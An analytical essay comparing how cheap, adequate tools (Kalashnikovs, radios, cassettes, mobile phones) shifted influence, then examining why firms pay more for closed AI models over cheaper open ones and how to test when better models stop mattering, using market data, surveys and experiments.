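The Soviet army adopted Mikhail Kalashnikov's AK-47 in the late 1940s. It was less accurate at long range than some of its rivals, but few soldiers could have taken advantage of greater accuracy. A 1952 American army study by Norman Hitchman concluded that infantrymen rarely fired their rifles effectively beyond about 300 yards. Reliability mattered more. The American M16 was lighter and more accurate, but early versions jammed so often in Vietnam that Congress investigated in 1967. A recruit could learn to use a Kalashnikov quickly,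 and it kept working even when he cleaned it badly.

The journalist C. J. Chivers argues in *The Gun* (2010) that the Kalashnikov's design explains only part of its spread. Communist governments ordered huge numbers of the rifles regardless of demand, helped allies build factories, and gave rifles to friendly armies and guerrillas. A common estimate is that about 100 million are in circulation, but The Loadout Room's *The Cost Of An AK-47 On The Black Market Across The World* (2017) quotes the writer Michael Hodges's estimate of as many as 200 million.

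Kalashnikov prices depend heavily on how well governments control their borders. Killicoat's *Weaponomics* uses journalists' accounts and field reports to build a price index for many countries and years. It finds that obstacles to illegal trade consistently helped to explain price differences, and that the collapse of the Soviet Union mattered less than people thought. According to Salon's *How is an AK-47 like a QWERTY keyboard?* (2007), the rifles were on average more than 200 dollars cheaper in Africa than elsewhere, mainly because of porous borders.

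The Oxford version of *Weaponomics* calls small arms the "specific capital of rebel groups", which a rebellion needs as a business needs machines. But rifles are a small part of a rebellion's cost. A discount of 200 dollars per rifle saves a rebel leader 200,000 dollars when arming 1,000 fighters. If feeding and paying each fighter costs two dollars a day, the same force needs 730,000 dollars a year before buying ammunition, and a Kalashnikov on automatic fire empties its usual 30-round magazine in about three seconds.

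Rebellions make rifles more expensive, so it is difficult to show that cheap rifles cause rebellions. In Iraq, a basic Kalashnikov sold for 80 to 150 dollars in 2003 and for 400 to 800 dollars in 2006, according to the Small Arms Survey (2007), a research project in Geneva. People wanted rifles for protection, crime and fighting, while foreign troops limited smuggling from neighbouring countries. A simple comparison of prices and conflict might therefore make expensive rifles look like a cause of war.

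Better evidence comes from a change in US gun law that was unrelated to events in Mexico but affected towns there. In 2004 a federal ban on many assault weapons expired, but California kept its own. The economists Arindrajit Dube and Oeindrila Dube and the political scientist Omar García-Ponce found that killings then rose more in Mexican towns near Texas, Arizona and New Mexico than in those near California. This suggests that easier access to such weapons increases violence, at least where criminal groups are already competing. It doesn't show that access alone can start a rebellion.

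When a government loses control of its own weapons, the effect can be much larger. In 1997 crowds in Albania looted more than half a million weapons from army depots after fraudulent investment schemes collapsed. Some reached guerrillas in neighbouring Kosovo, where a small rebellion against Serbia grew into a war the following year. The guerrillas already had a cause and recruits, and cheap weapons removed one of their main obstacles.

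Rifles alone do little against an air force. In the 1980s, Afghan rebels with Kalashnikovs could ambush Soviet convoys, but they had few defences against helicopters until the United States began supplying Stinger anti-aircraft missiles in 1986. Historians disagree about how much the missiles contributed to the Soviet withdrawal. The United States decided who got the missiles and later tried to buy back the unused ones.

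### Who controlled what the tool needed

Radio sets and cassettes both carried speech to people who might not be able to read, but only radio depended on someone else's transmitter. The Kalashnikov is an intermediate case, because the rifles were plentiful but some of the things fighters needed with them were not.

| Tool | What was good enough | What else it needed | Who gained influence |
|---|---|---|---|
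| Radio set | Intelligible speech | A station, which few people controlled | Whoever controlled the station |
| Cassette recorder | Intelligible speech after several rounds of copying | Blank tapes and people willing to pass them on | An opposition with no access to state media |
| Kalashnikov | Reliable fire at short range | Recruits, ammunition and sometimes heavier weapons | Rebels where the state was weak, and armies and foreign suppliers elsewhere |

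These cases suggest that a cheap tool spreads influence among more people when the other things they need to use it effectively are also cheap, and concentrates influence when one of the important ones stays scarce. Radio stations were scarce, much as online reach is for propaganda websites. This is only a rough guide, because three famous cases can't establish a general rule, and in Iran what was scarce included Khomeini's own standing.

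Mobile phones don't fit the claim well. They depend on networks that a few companies own and governments can order them to switch off, so influence should have gone to governments and phone companies. But Danning lists three studies that found more violent collective action in parts of Africa with better mobile coverage, which suggests that armed groups gained too. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach, who wrote one of these studies, think that phones make it easier for such groups to organise. Part of the pattern may come from reporting, since people with phones can tell journalists about attacks that would otherwise go unrecorded.

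In Iraq, by contrast, Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found fewer attacks on government and coalition forces where mobile phone coverage was better. They suggest that phones made it easier for residents to inform on insurgents and for the authorities to listen to calls.

A radio station's owner chooses every programme, whereas a phone company carries calls without approving what people say. A scarce complement, such as a radio station or a phone network, therefore concentrates influence only if its owner can decide who uses it and for what. In Iraq the authorities gained by listening to calls, without having to control what people said.

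A government that can't block particular callers can still cut everyone off, but that is a crude measure. Egypt's government shut down mobile service on 28 January 2011, during mass protests against President Mubarak, who resigned two weeks later. The political scientist Navid Hassanpour argues that the shutdown made the unrest worse, partly because people had to go out to learn what was happening.

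## Why adequate cheap models are often passed over

Radios, cassette recorders and Kalashnikovs spread because people took the cheap version once it worked well enough. Companies that use AI have been slower to do this. If they wanted only adequate quality, they would choose the cheapest model that can do each job, but in 2025 most of them didn't.

### Paying six times as much

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to hundreds of models through one account. From May to September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter and brought in about 96% of the revenue. Open models cost about a sixth as much per token and scored about 90% as high as closed models on PhD-level science questions.

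Some buyers could apparently have had a better model for less money. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B scored 75% on those questions and 52% on programming problems, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 67% and 46%. Qwen cost 18 cents per million tokens, compared with 2 dollars for GPT-4.1, but developers used GPT-4.1 far more.

To estimate the waste, Nagle and Yue looked each week for closed models that scored lower and cost more than some open model, then recalculated the bill as if everyone using those models had switched to the open one. The average price fell by about 70% and scores rose by about 14%. Scaled up to the whole market, the saving was $24.8 billion for 2025. That figure is very rough, because OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market. The calculation also assumes that the new model would use as many tokens as the old one, but a model that reasons at length before answering can use many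 more.

Some of these users could also have saved money by moving to a newer closed model that was cheaper and better. So part of the waste probably came from people not revisiting their choice of model, and had nothing to do with openness.

### The traffic moved in 2026

Open models then gained ground quickly. Their share of tokens passing through the web company Vercel's gateway rose from 11% in April 2026 to 36% in July, according to its *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume*. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, gives 56% for August. Two estimates cover OpenRouter in September, one from its head of insights, Walker, in *The Current State of AI Tokenomics*, and one from the consulting firm Capgemini, reported by Marchandon in *Most large firms plan higher open-weight AI use to cap bills*.

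If open models have a share $s$ of the tokens and a share $v$ of the spending, the average price of an open token relative to a closed one is

$$r = \frac{v}{1-v} \times \frac{1-s}{s}$$

| Platform and date | Share of tokens | Share of spending | Relative price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, May to September 2025 (Nagle and Yue) | 21% | 4% | 17% |
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36% | almost 9% | about 18% |
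| OpenRouter, late September 2026 (Walker) | about 60% | 26% | 23% |
| OpenRouter, September 2026 (Marchandon) | 72% | 27% | 14% |

The discount on open models was about the same in 2026 as in 2025, yet their share of OpenRouter traffic roughly tripled, so price alone can't explain the growth. Open models had become good enough for more jobs, and AI bills had grown. In Capgemini's survey of 500 executives at large companies, 59% said AI spending had run well over budget. Half still planned to keep closed models for work complex enough to justify the cost.

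Closed models grew too. Walker puts OpenRouter's traffic at 164 trillion tokens a week in late September, up from about half a trillion in January 2025. Closed models handled 40% of the September traffic, which was still over a hundred times the platform's entire volume that January. Much of the new open traffic probably comes from software agents, which repeatedly send long texts to a model, so open models' share of tokens may not reflect their share of useful work. Customers of both gateways can also switch models very easily, so their choices are a poor guide to those of a bank with a three-year contract.

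*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that a model priced 10% lower got only about 0.5 to 0.7% more use. But this figure comes from comparing different models, and the better ones tend to cost more, so it probably understates how much a price cut would increase any one model's use.

A cheap model can also help buyers who never use it. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) argues that open models don't need market share to set the price. Anthropic told investors that customers might move to cheaper models, and in November it cut the price of its newest Claude Fable model by 20%, according to Inc. Russia. The timing doesn't prove that open models caused the cut.

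### Reasons to refuse the cheaper model

Nagle and Yue list many possible reasons why buyers stick with closed models, but could not measure them separately. Buyers would behave differently depending on the reason.

| Possible reason | What buyers would do if it were the main one |
|---|---|
| Real differences in quality | Try the cheap model on their own work and go back |
| Switching costs | Choose cheap models for new projects but not for old ones |
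| Security | Accept an open model from a host they trust |
| Legal cover | Switch once a large supplier offers the open model under its usual contract |
| Ignorance | Switch as soon as somebody shows them a comparison |

Quality differences can be real even when public scores are close. The newsletter Interconnects, in *What comes next with open models*, claims that many of the most impressive gains in closed models don't show up on public benchmarks, which fits CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 did much worse on a private programming test. A small difference can easily justify a sixfold price. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent per task and fails 5% of the time, while the expensive one costs 6 cents and fails 3% of the time. If a failure costs $F$ dollars to put right, the expensive model is the better buy when

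$$0.06 + 0.03F < 0.01 + 0.05F$$

or whenever a failure costs more than 2.50 dollars, which is a few minutes of an employee's time.

Sometimes a buyer's own test favours the cheap model. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) compared nine models on treatment decisions for cancer patients. The full test cost $2.07 to run with the open GLM-5 and $38.60 with GPT-5.5, and at least one of the cheaper models matched or beat GPT-5.5. A hospital could still reasonably decide that none of the nine was good enough.

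Switching models seems easy for the heaviest users. Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* found that high-volume customers used more than 30 models on average. Switching takes much more work for a company that has spent months adjusting its instructions to one model.

Nagle and Yue met organisations that mistakenly feared a Chinese model could pass their questions to China even if they ran it on their own computers. About two thirds of the open-weight tokens on OpenRouter go to models from Chinese labs, but American companies host 44% of the traffic on Chinese-built models. American hosts carry risks too. Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other companies, disclosed two breaches in the autumn of 2026 that exposed data belonging to customers including Notion and Uber.

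A company could separate most of these reasons with a trial. It would send a random tenth of its requests to the cheap model without telling the staff who use the answers, then compare how much work got finished and how many mistakes people had to fix. If the results matched and managers still refused to switch, quality would not be the reason. The company could then offer managers the same model through their existing supplier to learn whether they were worried about the model or about who would be responsible for it.

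### From having a model to getting a result

A company may still gain very little from choosing the right model. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. TechInformed reports a government estimate of just over 21% for the second quarter. Older figures in this series are much lower, partly because in November 2025 the bureau stopped asking about AI use in "producing goods or services" and began asking about its use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

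Larger firms are more likely to use AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the same survey, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, and that these firms accounted for 32% of employment. 57% of these firms used it in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

*The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) at the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above a billion dollars were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Smaller organisations stayed at 22%. The share of respondents reporting any effect on operating profit also stayed flat, at 37%. These are managers' own reports, and a new system may take more than a year to pay off. But agents had also not spread far within most companies. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*,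 only 12% of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, the leading function, and 3% in manufacturing.

A study of software development shows more precisely where the gains disappear. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately.

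| Measure | Increase with all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases of finished software | 30% |

In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. These figures leave out software that companies write for themselves, which might have benefited more.

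Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines what the previous stage delivers, $X$, with human effort, $H$, such as reviewing code. They estimate that the two substitute for each other very poorly, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If both have equal weight (an assumption made here for simplicity), a stage produces

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

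If $X = H = 1$ at the start and AI raises the amount of code to 2.8 while the reviewers work as before, output rises to 1.24. Unlimited code would raise it to only 1.26. Once code is plentiful, a better model for writing it adds almost nothing, and the company gains more from speeding up review.

### Data, distribution and staff routines

What a company needs besides the model is what Teece called complementary assets, and three matter especially in business.

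Most managers mention private data first, but its value depends on the kind of data. In 2023 Bloomberg, which sells financial information, trained its own language model partly on its large archive of financial documents. Later that year, researchers found that GPT-4, a general model, did better on several public tests of financial language. Bloomberg still has today's bond prices, which no model can work out from old documents. A rival can buy some such data from its owner or from brokers, but a company builds up records of its own customers only by serving them, so established firms hold most of these records. The tools for using the data are easier to buy. In November 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks announced it was paying $4.5 billion for Applied Compute, whose software lets businesses train their own models.

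Distribution means reaching people through products they already use. Meta released its first frontier model in October 2026, but Patience points out that the company has no cloud business or enterprise sales force to sell it. Meta's social apps reach billions of consumers but do little to get its model into a company's accounting department, while Microsoft, Google and Salesforce already sell to such departments. Meta could pay cloud companies to sell its model or buy a firm that has customers, but building a sales force that companies trust would take years.

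Developers are much easier to reach. DeepSeek rose from under 1% of tokens on Vercel's gateway in April to second place, behind Anthropic, in July. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) similarly places most of the competitive pressure on the model rather than on the services around it, but warns that these services may not stay distinctive.

Integration means fitting a tool into a company's systems and its staff's daily work. The classic example is the electric motor. At first, factories replaced their steam engine with one large motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The big gains came around the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations, when owners put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the floor to suit the work. Anyone could buy the motors and copy the layout, but managers and workers had to learn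 new routines in each factory. A company can hire consultants to speed this up, though the knowledge of how its work really gets done stays with its staff.

### Skills, diffusion and agents that might do the work

Much the same may be true of countries. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gained most from general-purpose technologies by widely spreading the skills to use them. Around 1900 Germany had outstanding chemists, but the United States trained far more ordinary mechanical engineers and used machinery throughout its economy. Later Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips, while American universities trained enough people in computing for the rest of the economy to use it. If Ding is right, a country with adequate models and many people who can apply them may grow faster than one with the best model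 and few such people. His evidence comes from a few countries that differed in many other ways. It also concerns growth over decades, so it is less relevant to contests such as hacking, where a lead of a few months can matter.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish progress in models from the building of applications and from their adoption. They argue that the slow pace at which people and organisations change limits adoption. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

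Capable agents may be able to do the integration themselves. An agent that can read a company's old software, connect it to a new system and test the result would remove work that used to take consultants months. Agents are already widely used, and in February 2026 they passed people as the main source of tokens on OpenRouter. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete, which only suggests code as the programmer types, raised releases by 10%, while agents that work alongside the programmer raised them by 20%. Their estimates suggest that agents help at later stages of development, where autocomplete doesn't.

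But those agents increased lines of code by 741%, compared with 228% for autocomplete, so an even smaller share of the extra code reached users. People still had to review the code. McKinsey's flat profit figure also shows no sign yet that agents have removed the bottleneck in other kinds of work, although the survey ended in June and the models have improved since.

If agents learn to handle integration, companies may pass over cheap models for that job, because it involves long chains of steps, where those models lag the most. A company might then rent the best model for a few weeks to connect its systems and use a cheap one for daily work. Fireworks already recommends something similar, with strong models for planning and unusual problems and cheaper ones for most operations, though it makes its money from running the cheaper ones. A company that used an agent for integration would still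 have to give it access to its systems and find someone willing to take responsibility for the agent's changes.

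## How to find the point where a better model stops mattering

Most of the evidence in the earlier cases comes from comparing AI with no AI, or two models with each other. Finding the point where improvement stops helping requires comparing several models of different quality on the same job. Suppose a residents' group uses a language model to write objections to building projects and wonders whether to pay for a better one.

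### Testing a single task

The group should first name the result it wants, which is for the council to reject or change a project. Benchmarks of writing quality don't measure this, and neither do most tests of professional work. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* notes that GDPval, which covers a wide range of jobs that take about a day, gives the model self-contained tasks. Residents, by contrast, have to find out which projects are planned and which rules apply.

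Next, the group should pick the model for each letter at random and plot the share of successful objections against model quality. If it saved the best model for the hardest cases, that model might look useless. Published scores don't solve this problem. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) warns that plots of these scores also reflect how developers trained their models and which tests they aimed at.

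When a curve goes flat, the reason still needs to be explained. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how much models improve with more computation per task. On a simulated cyber attack, both the oldest and the newest model stopped improving within the tested range, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to have been too weak to get any further, while Mythos Preview had already completed most of the attack.

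The group can check whether an opponent reacts by keeping its old model in the test for a year or so. If that model's letters succeed less often over time, something other than the model has changed. Developers may have started using AI to answer objections, or officials may trust polished letters less, as employers did with cover letters.

Rare failures need a separate test. One letter that cites an invented law could discredit the group. Suppose the group can accept one such letter in 300. To be 95% confident that the model does no worse, it would have to check about 900 letters and find no invented laws, because a model that fails once in 300 letters would pass that test about 5% of the time: $(1 - 1/300)^{900} \approx 0.05$. Few residents' groups write that many letters, so someone should check every citation, whichever model they use.

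An average also hides whether a model keeps failing at the same tasks. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models the same tasks five times each and scored their consistency as

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2p_t - 1)^2$$

where $T$ is the number of tasks and $p_t$ the share of attempts at task $t$ that succeed. A model that always passes 80% of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. A model that passes every task 80% of the time scores 0.36. Both are right equally often, but the owner of the consistent one can learn which tasks to keep away from it.

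Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. However, the newest models broke rules much less often in simulated customer service. The study covers only two benchmarks, so a company should still repeat the test on its own work.

If a much better model doesn't change the result, something else is limiting the result. Officials may have time to read only a few letters, or the law may oblige them to approve any project that meets the rules. The group could look for the limit by changing one other thing at a time, such as by having a planning lawyer review a random half of the letters. If that helps, a better model might start to matter again, so the finding that it doesn't matter holds only while everything else stays the same.

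### Whether people upgrade when they can

People who could easily switch to a better model but don't may already have all the quality they need, or they may not have bothered. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied code changes on GitHub in which developers moved away from models that AI companies were shutting down. An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date, although a typical change to a simple program added only six lines. Developers who put off a change they have to make will probably put off an optional one too.

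Users can change models for reasons other than quality, so switching doesn't prove that quality mattered. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), from a company that sells contact-centre software, lists reasons including cost, speed and expansion to a region where the old model isn't available. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that the DeepSeek models that dominated the traffic it studied lost share to other models, including the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Some users may have decided that they needed less capability.

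Others prefer an old model for reasons that general tests miss. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of the campaign to keep GPT-4o, argues that people get used to how a model behaves, so an update can help some users and disrupt the work of others. Users may also fail to notice that a weak model is getting them worse results, as in Anthropic's office market. The group would therefore learn more by giving the better model to a random half of its letter-writers for a month than by waiting to see who asks for it.

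### Consultants, analysts and managers with 13 models

In the translation experiment, ten times the training compute made translators 12.3% faster. Merali followed it with a broader experiment in 2025. Over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks that took 26 minutes on average, such as analysing a test of a shop's checkout page or judging whether Greece suits a textile factory. Each person got either no AI or one of 13 models, chosen at random. They earned $15 per task, and another $15 if an expert graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

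| Comparison | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Model released a year later | 8% less time | 0.04 |
| Ten times the training compute | 6% less time | 0.31 |
| Ten times the compute, model working alone | Grade 0.51 points higher | below 0.01 |
| Ten times the compute, person using the model | No clear change in grade | 0.85 |
| Any AI compared with none, analysis and writing | $1.58 more per minute | below 0.001 |
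| Any AI compared with none, tasks that need other tools | $0.34 more per minute | 0.46 |

The grades in the third and fourth rows are for analysis and writing tasks only.

Merali estimates that larger training runs produced 56% of the yearly saving in time and better algorithms the other 44%. Compute grew about 6.1-fold a year, so the share due to compute is roughly

$$\frac{0.0608 \times \log_{10} 6.1}{12 \times 0.0069} \approx \frac{0.048}{0.083} \approx 58\%$$

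where 0.0608 is the fall in the logarithm of time for ten times the compute and 0.0069 the fall per month of release date. (The paper gives 56% in its abstract and 58% in its discussion.) Algorithms get whatever is left over.

This split is very uncertain, because the margin of error on the compute estimate runs from no effect to more than the whole yearly gain. Newer models also tend to have more compute, so the compute estimate probably includes some of the progress in algorithms. Even the 8% includes comparisons with people who had no AI, whom Merali counted as if they had used a model from November 2022.

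The yearly saving was 10.7% on analysis and writing but 4.8% on tasks that needed other tools, such as drawing up a project schedule in a spreadsheet. After adjusting for differences between participants, the figures are about 10.5% and 9.6%, so this gap may not be real. The gap in earnings is better supported. The participants had only a text chatbot with little access to other software, so they had to do the spreadsheet work themselves. Connecting the chatbot to the spreadsheet might have helped them more than a better model would have.

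The people also limited quality. The best models working alone earned grades above 6, while people averaged about 3.5 without AI and about 4.3 with it, whichever model they used. They improved weak models' drafts but made strong models' drafts worse. An employer who looked only at the staff's finished work might conclude that the models had stopped improving. However, the data also fit a gain of up to about 0.27 points per tenfold increase in compute, which would matter to an employer who wants work graded 5 or better.

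How much AI helped depends heavily on the measure. Earnings per minute rose by 81% with AI (50% before adjustment), but the average task got only 6% to 9% shorter, a reduction that could have been due to chance. Average earnings per minute give a lot of weight to the few people who finish very quickly.

The experiment skipped several steps of the procedure. Managers chose a steel supplier, but nobody played the supplier and bargained with them. The paper reports average grades rather than the rate of costly mistakes, and participants couldn't choose their model. In May 2025, Merali registered a plan for 16 models and five professions, including solicitors and software engineers. The paper covers three professions and cites a different registration, so it is unclear whether the others were part of a separate study.

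### Three mistakes about ceilings

Users may still need a better model after scores on a benchmark stop improving. In the inference study, every model tested on HealthBench, a set of health questions, stopped gaining from extra computation well within the usual budget. This plateau reflects the test and the way its graders score it, and patients may still need better medical advice than the models give. Whether scores level off also depends on the test. In *Prescriptive Scaling*, small models outdid larger ones more often on hard mathematics than on tests that need a lot of knowledge.

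Another mistake is to judge a tool by what people use it for today. Even the best system failed most of the difficult texts in the *Last Translation Benchmark*, though *State of AI* suggests that translation may be "solved" because OpenRouter's customers buy little of it and pay low prices. People who need difficult texts translated may not be sending them to a model, in which case they wouldn't appear in the usage data.

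As good models get cheaper, people also find new tasks for them that have higher thresholds. On OpenRouter, programming rose from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late that year. The average request grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000 in less than two years, mostly because programmers began sending much more code. Other kinds of requests stayed about the same length, so thresholds don't seem to rise everywhere. Length is only a rough sign of difficulty, but the growth suggests that programmers moved on to bigger jobs once a model could handle the small ones.

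*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) warns governments that a model that is adequate today may be outdated within months, and that their users may gradually leave for alternatives. Any claim that a model is good enough should therefore include a date and a task.

### The AI cases side by side

In the table, "strong" evidence means that a natural or randomised experiment measured the result in a real market. "Moderate" means that good data measured something close to the result, and "weak" means that the row is based mostly on individual cases and reasoning.

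| Case | Adequate quality reached? | Contested? | Scarce complement | Who holds it | Direction of influence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating everyday text | Yes, in major languages | No | Foreign buyers | Marketplaces | Spreads | Strong for trade |
| Propaganda websites | Yes | Only in avoiding detection | Readers | Platforms and people with followers | Concentrates | Moderate |
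| Political persuasion | Probably for messages, unclear for conversations | Yes, once both sides use AI | People willing to listen | Chatbot companies and platforms | Concentrates | Moderate |
| Surveillance | Yes for sorting posts, unclear for following people | Partly | Private data, legal power, officers | States | Concentrates | Weak |
| Government clerical work | Yes for sorting and drafting, not for whole decisions | Rarely | Legal authority | Governments | Concentrates | Weak |
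| Customer service | Yes for routine questions | No, though firms compete on price | Customers and their records | Established firms | Spreads where firms compete | Moderate |
| Open-source investigation | Yes for finding ships and suggesting locations | Yes, against forgers | Recent images, power to punish | Satellite companies, governments | Unclear | Moderate |
| Bargaining | Only for avoiding bad deals | Yes | A better model than the other side's | Leading AI companies and their customers | Concentrates | Moderate |
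| Job applications | Yes | Yes, but employers discount the letters | Reputation | Established workers | Concentrates | Moderate |
| Email fraud | Yes for writing, not for passing filters | Yes | Data about senders | Large mail providers | Unclear | Weak |

The persuasion row is difficult to fill in because the experiments don't reproduce a real campaign. For single messages, a curve that levels off fits the data only slightly better than one that keeps rising. For conversations, nobody has tested a cheap model against the best one on the same voters. A useful experiment would let each participant talk to both sides, with the models assigned at random, and would recruit people who hadn't signed up for paid surveys. If the cheap model did about as well, campaigns would be limited by how many people are willing to listen rather than by the quality of their models.

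Surveillance involves both sorting posts and following individual people, and a better model probably stops mattering at a different point for each. Outsiders can't test an agency's software, but researchers could ask a few hundred volunteers to donate a year of their own records, have each model build profiles from them, and count the mistakes. It is also uncertain who would gain influence, because companies could gain some of the power that states now hold if data brokers sold them enough records.

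For open-source investigation, the answer depends on what counts as influence. Knowledge has spread to small states and volunteers, but exposure seems to have mattered in Cameroon and not in the Iran war. We can't tell from such famous cases how often exposure works. Researchers could take every investigation that a few groups published over several years, including the forgotten ones, and count how many led to an arrest, a fine or a change of policy.
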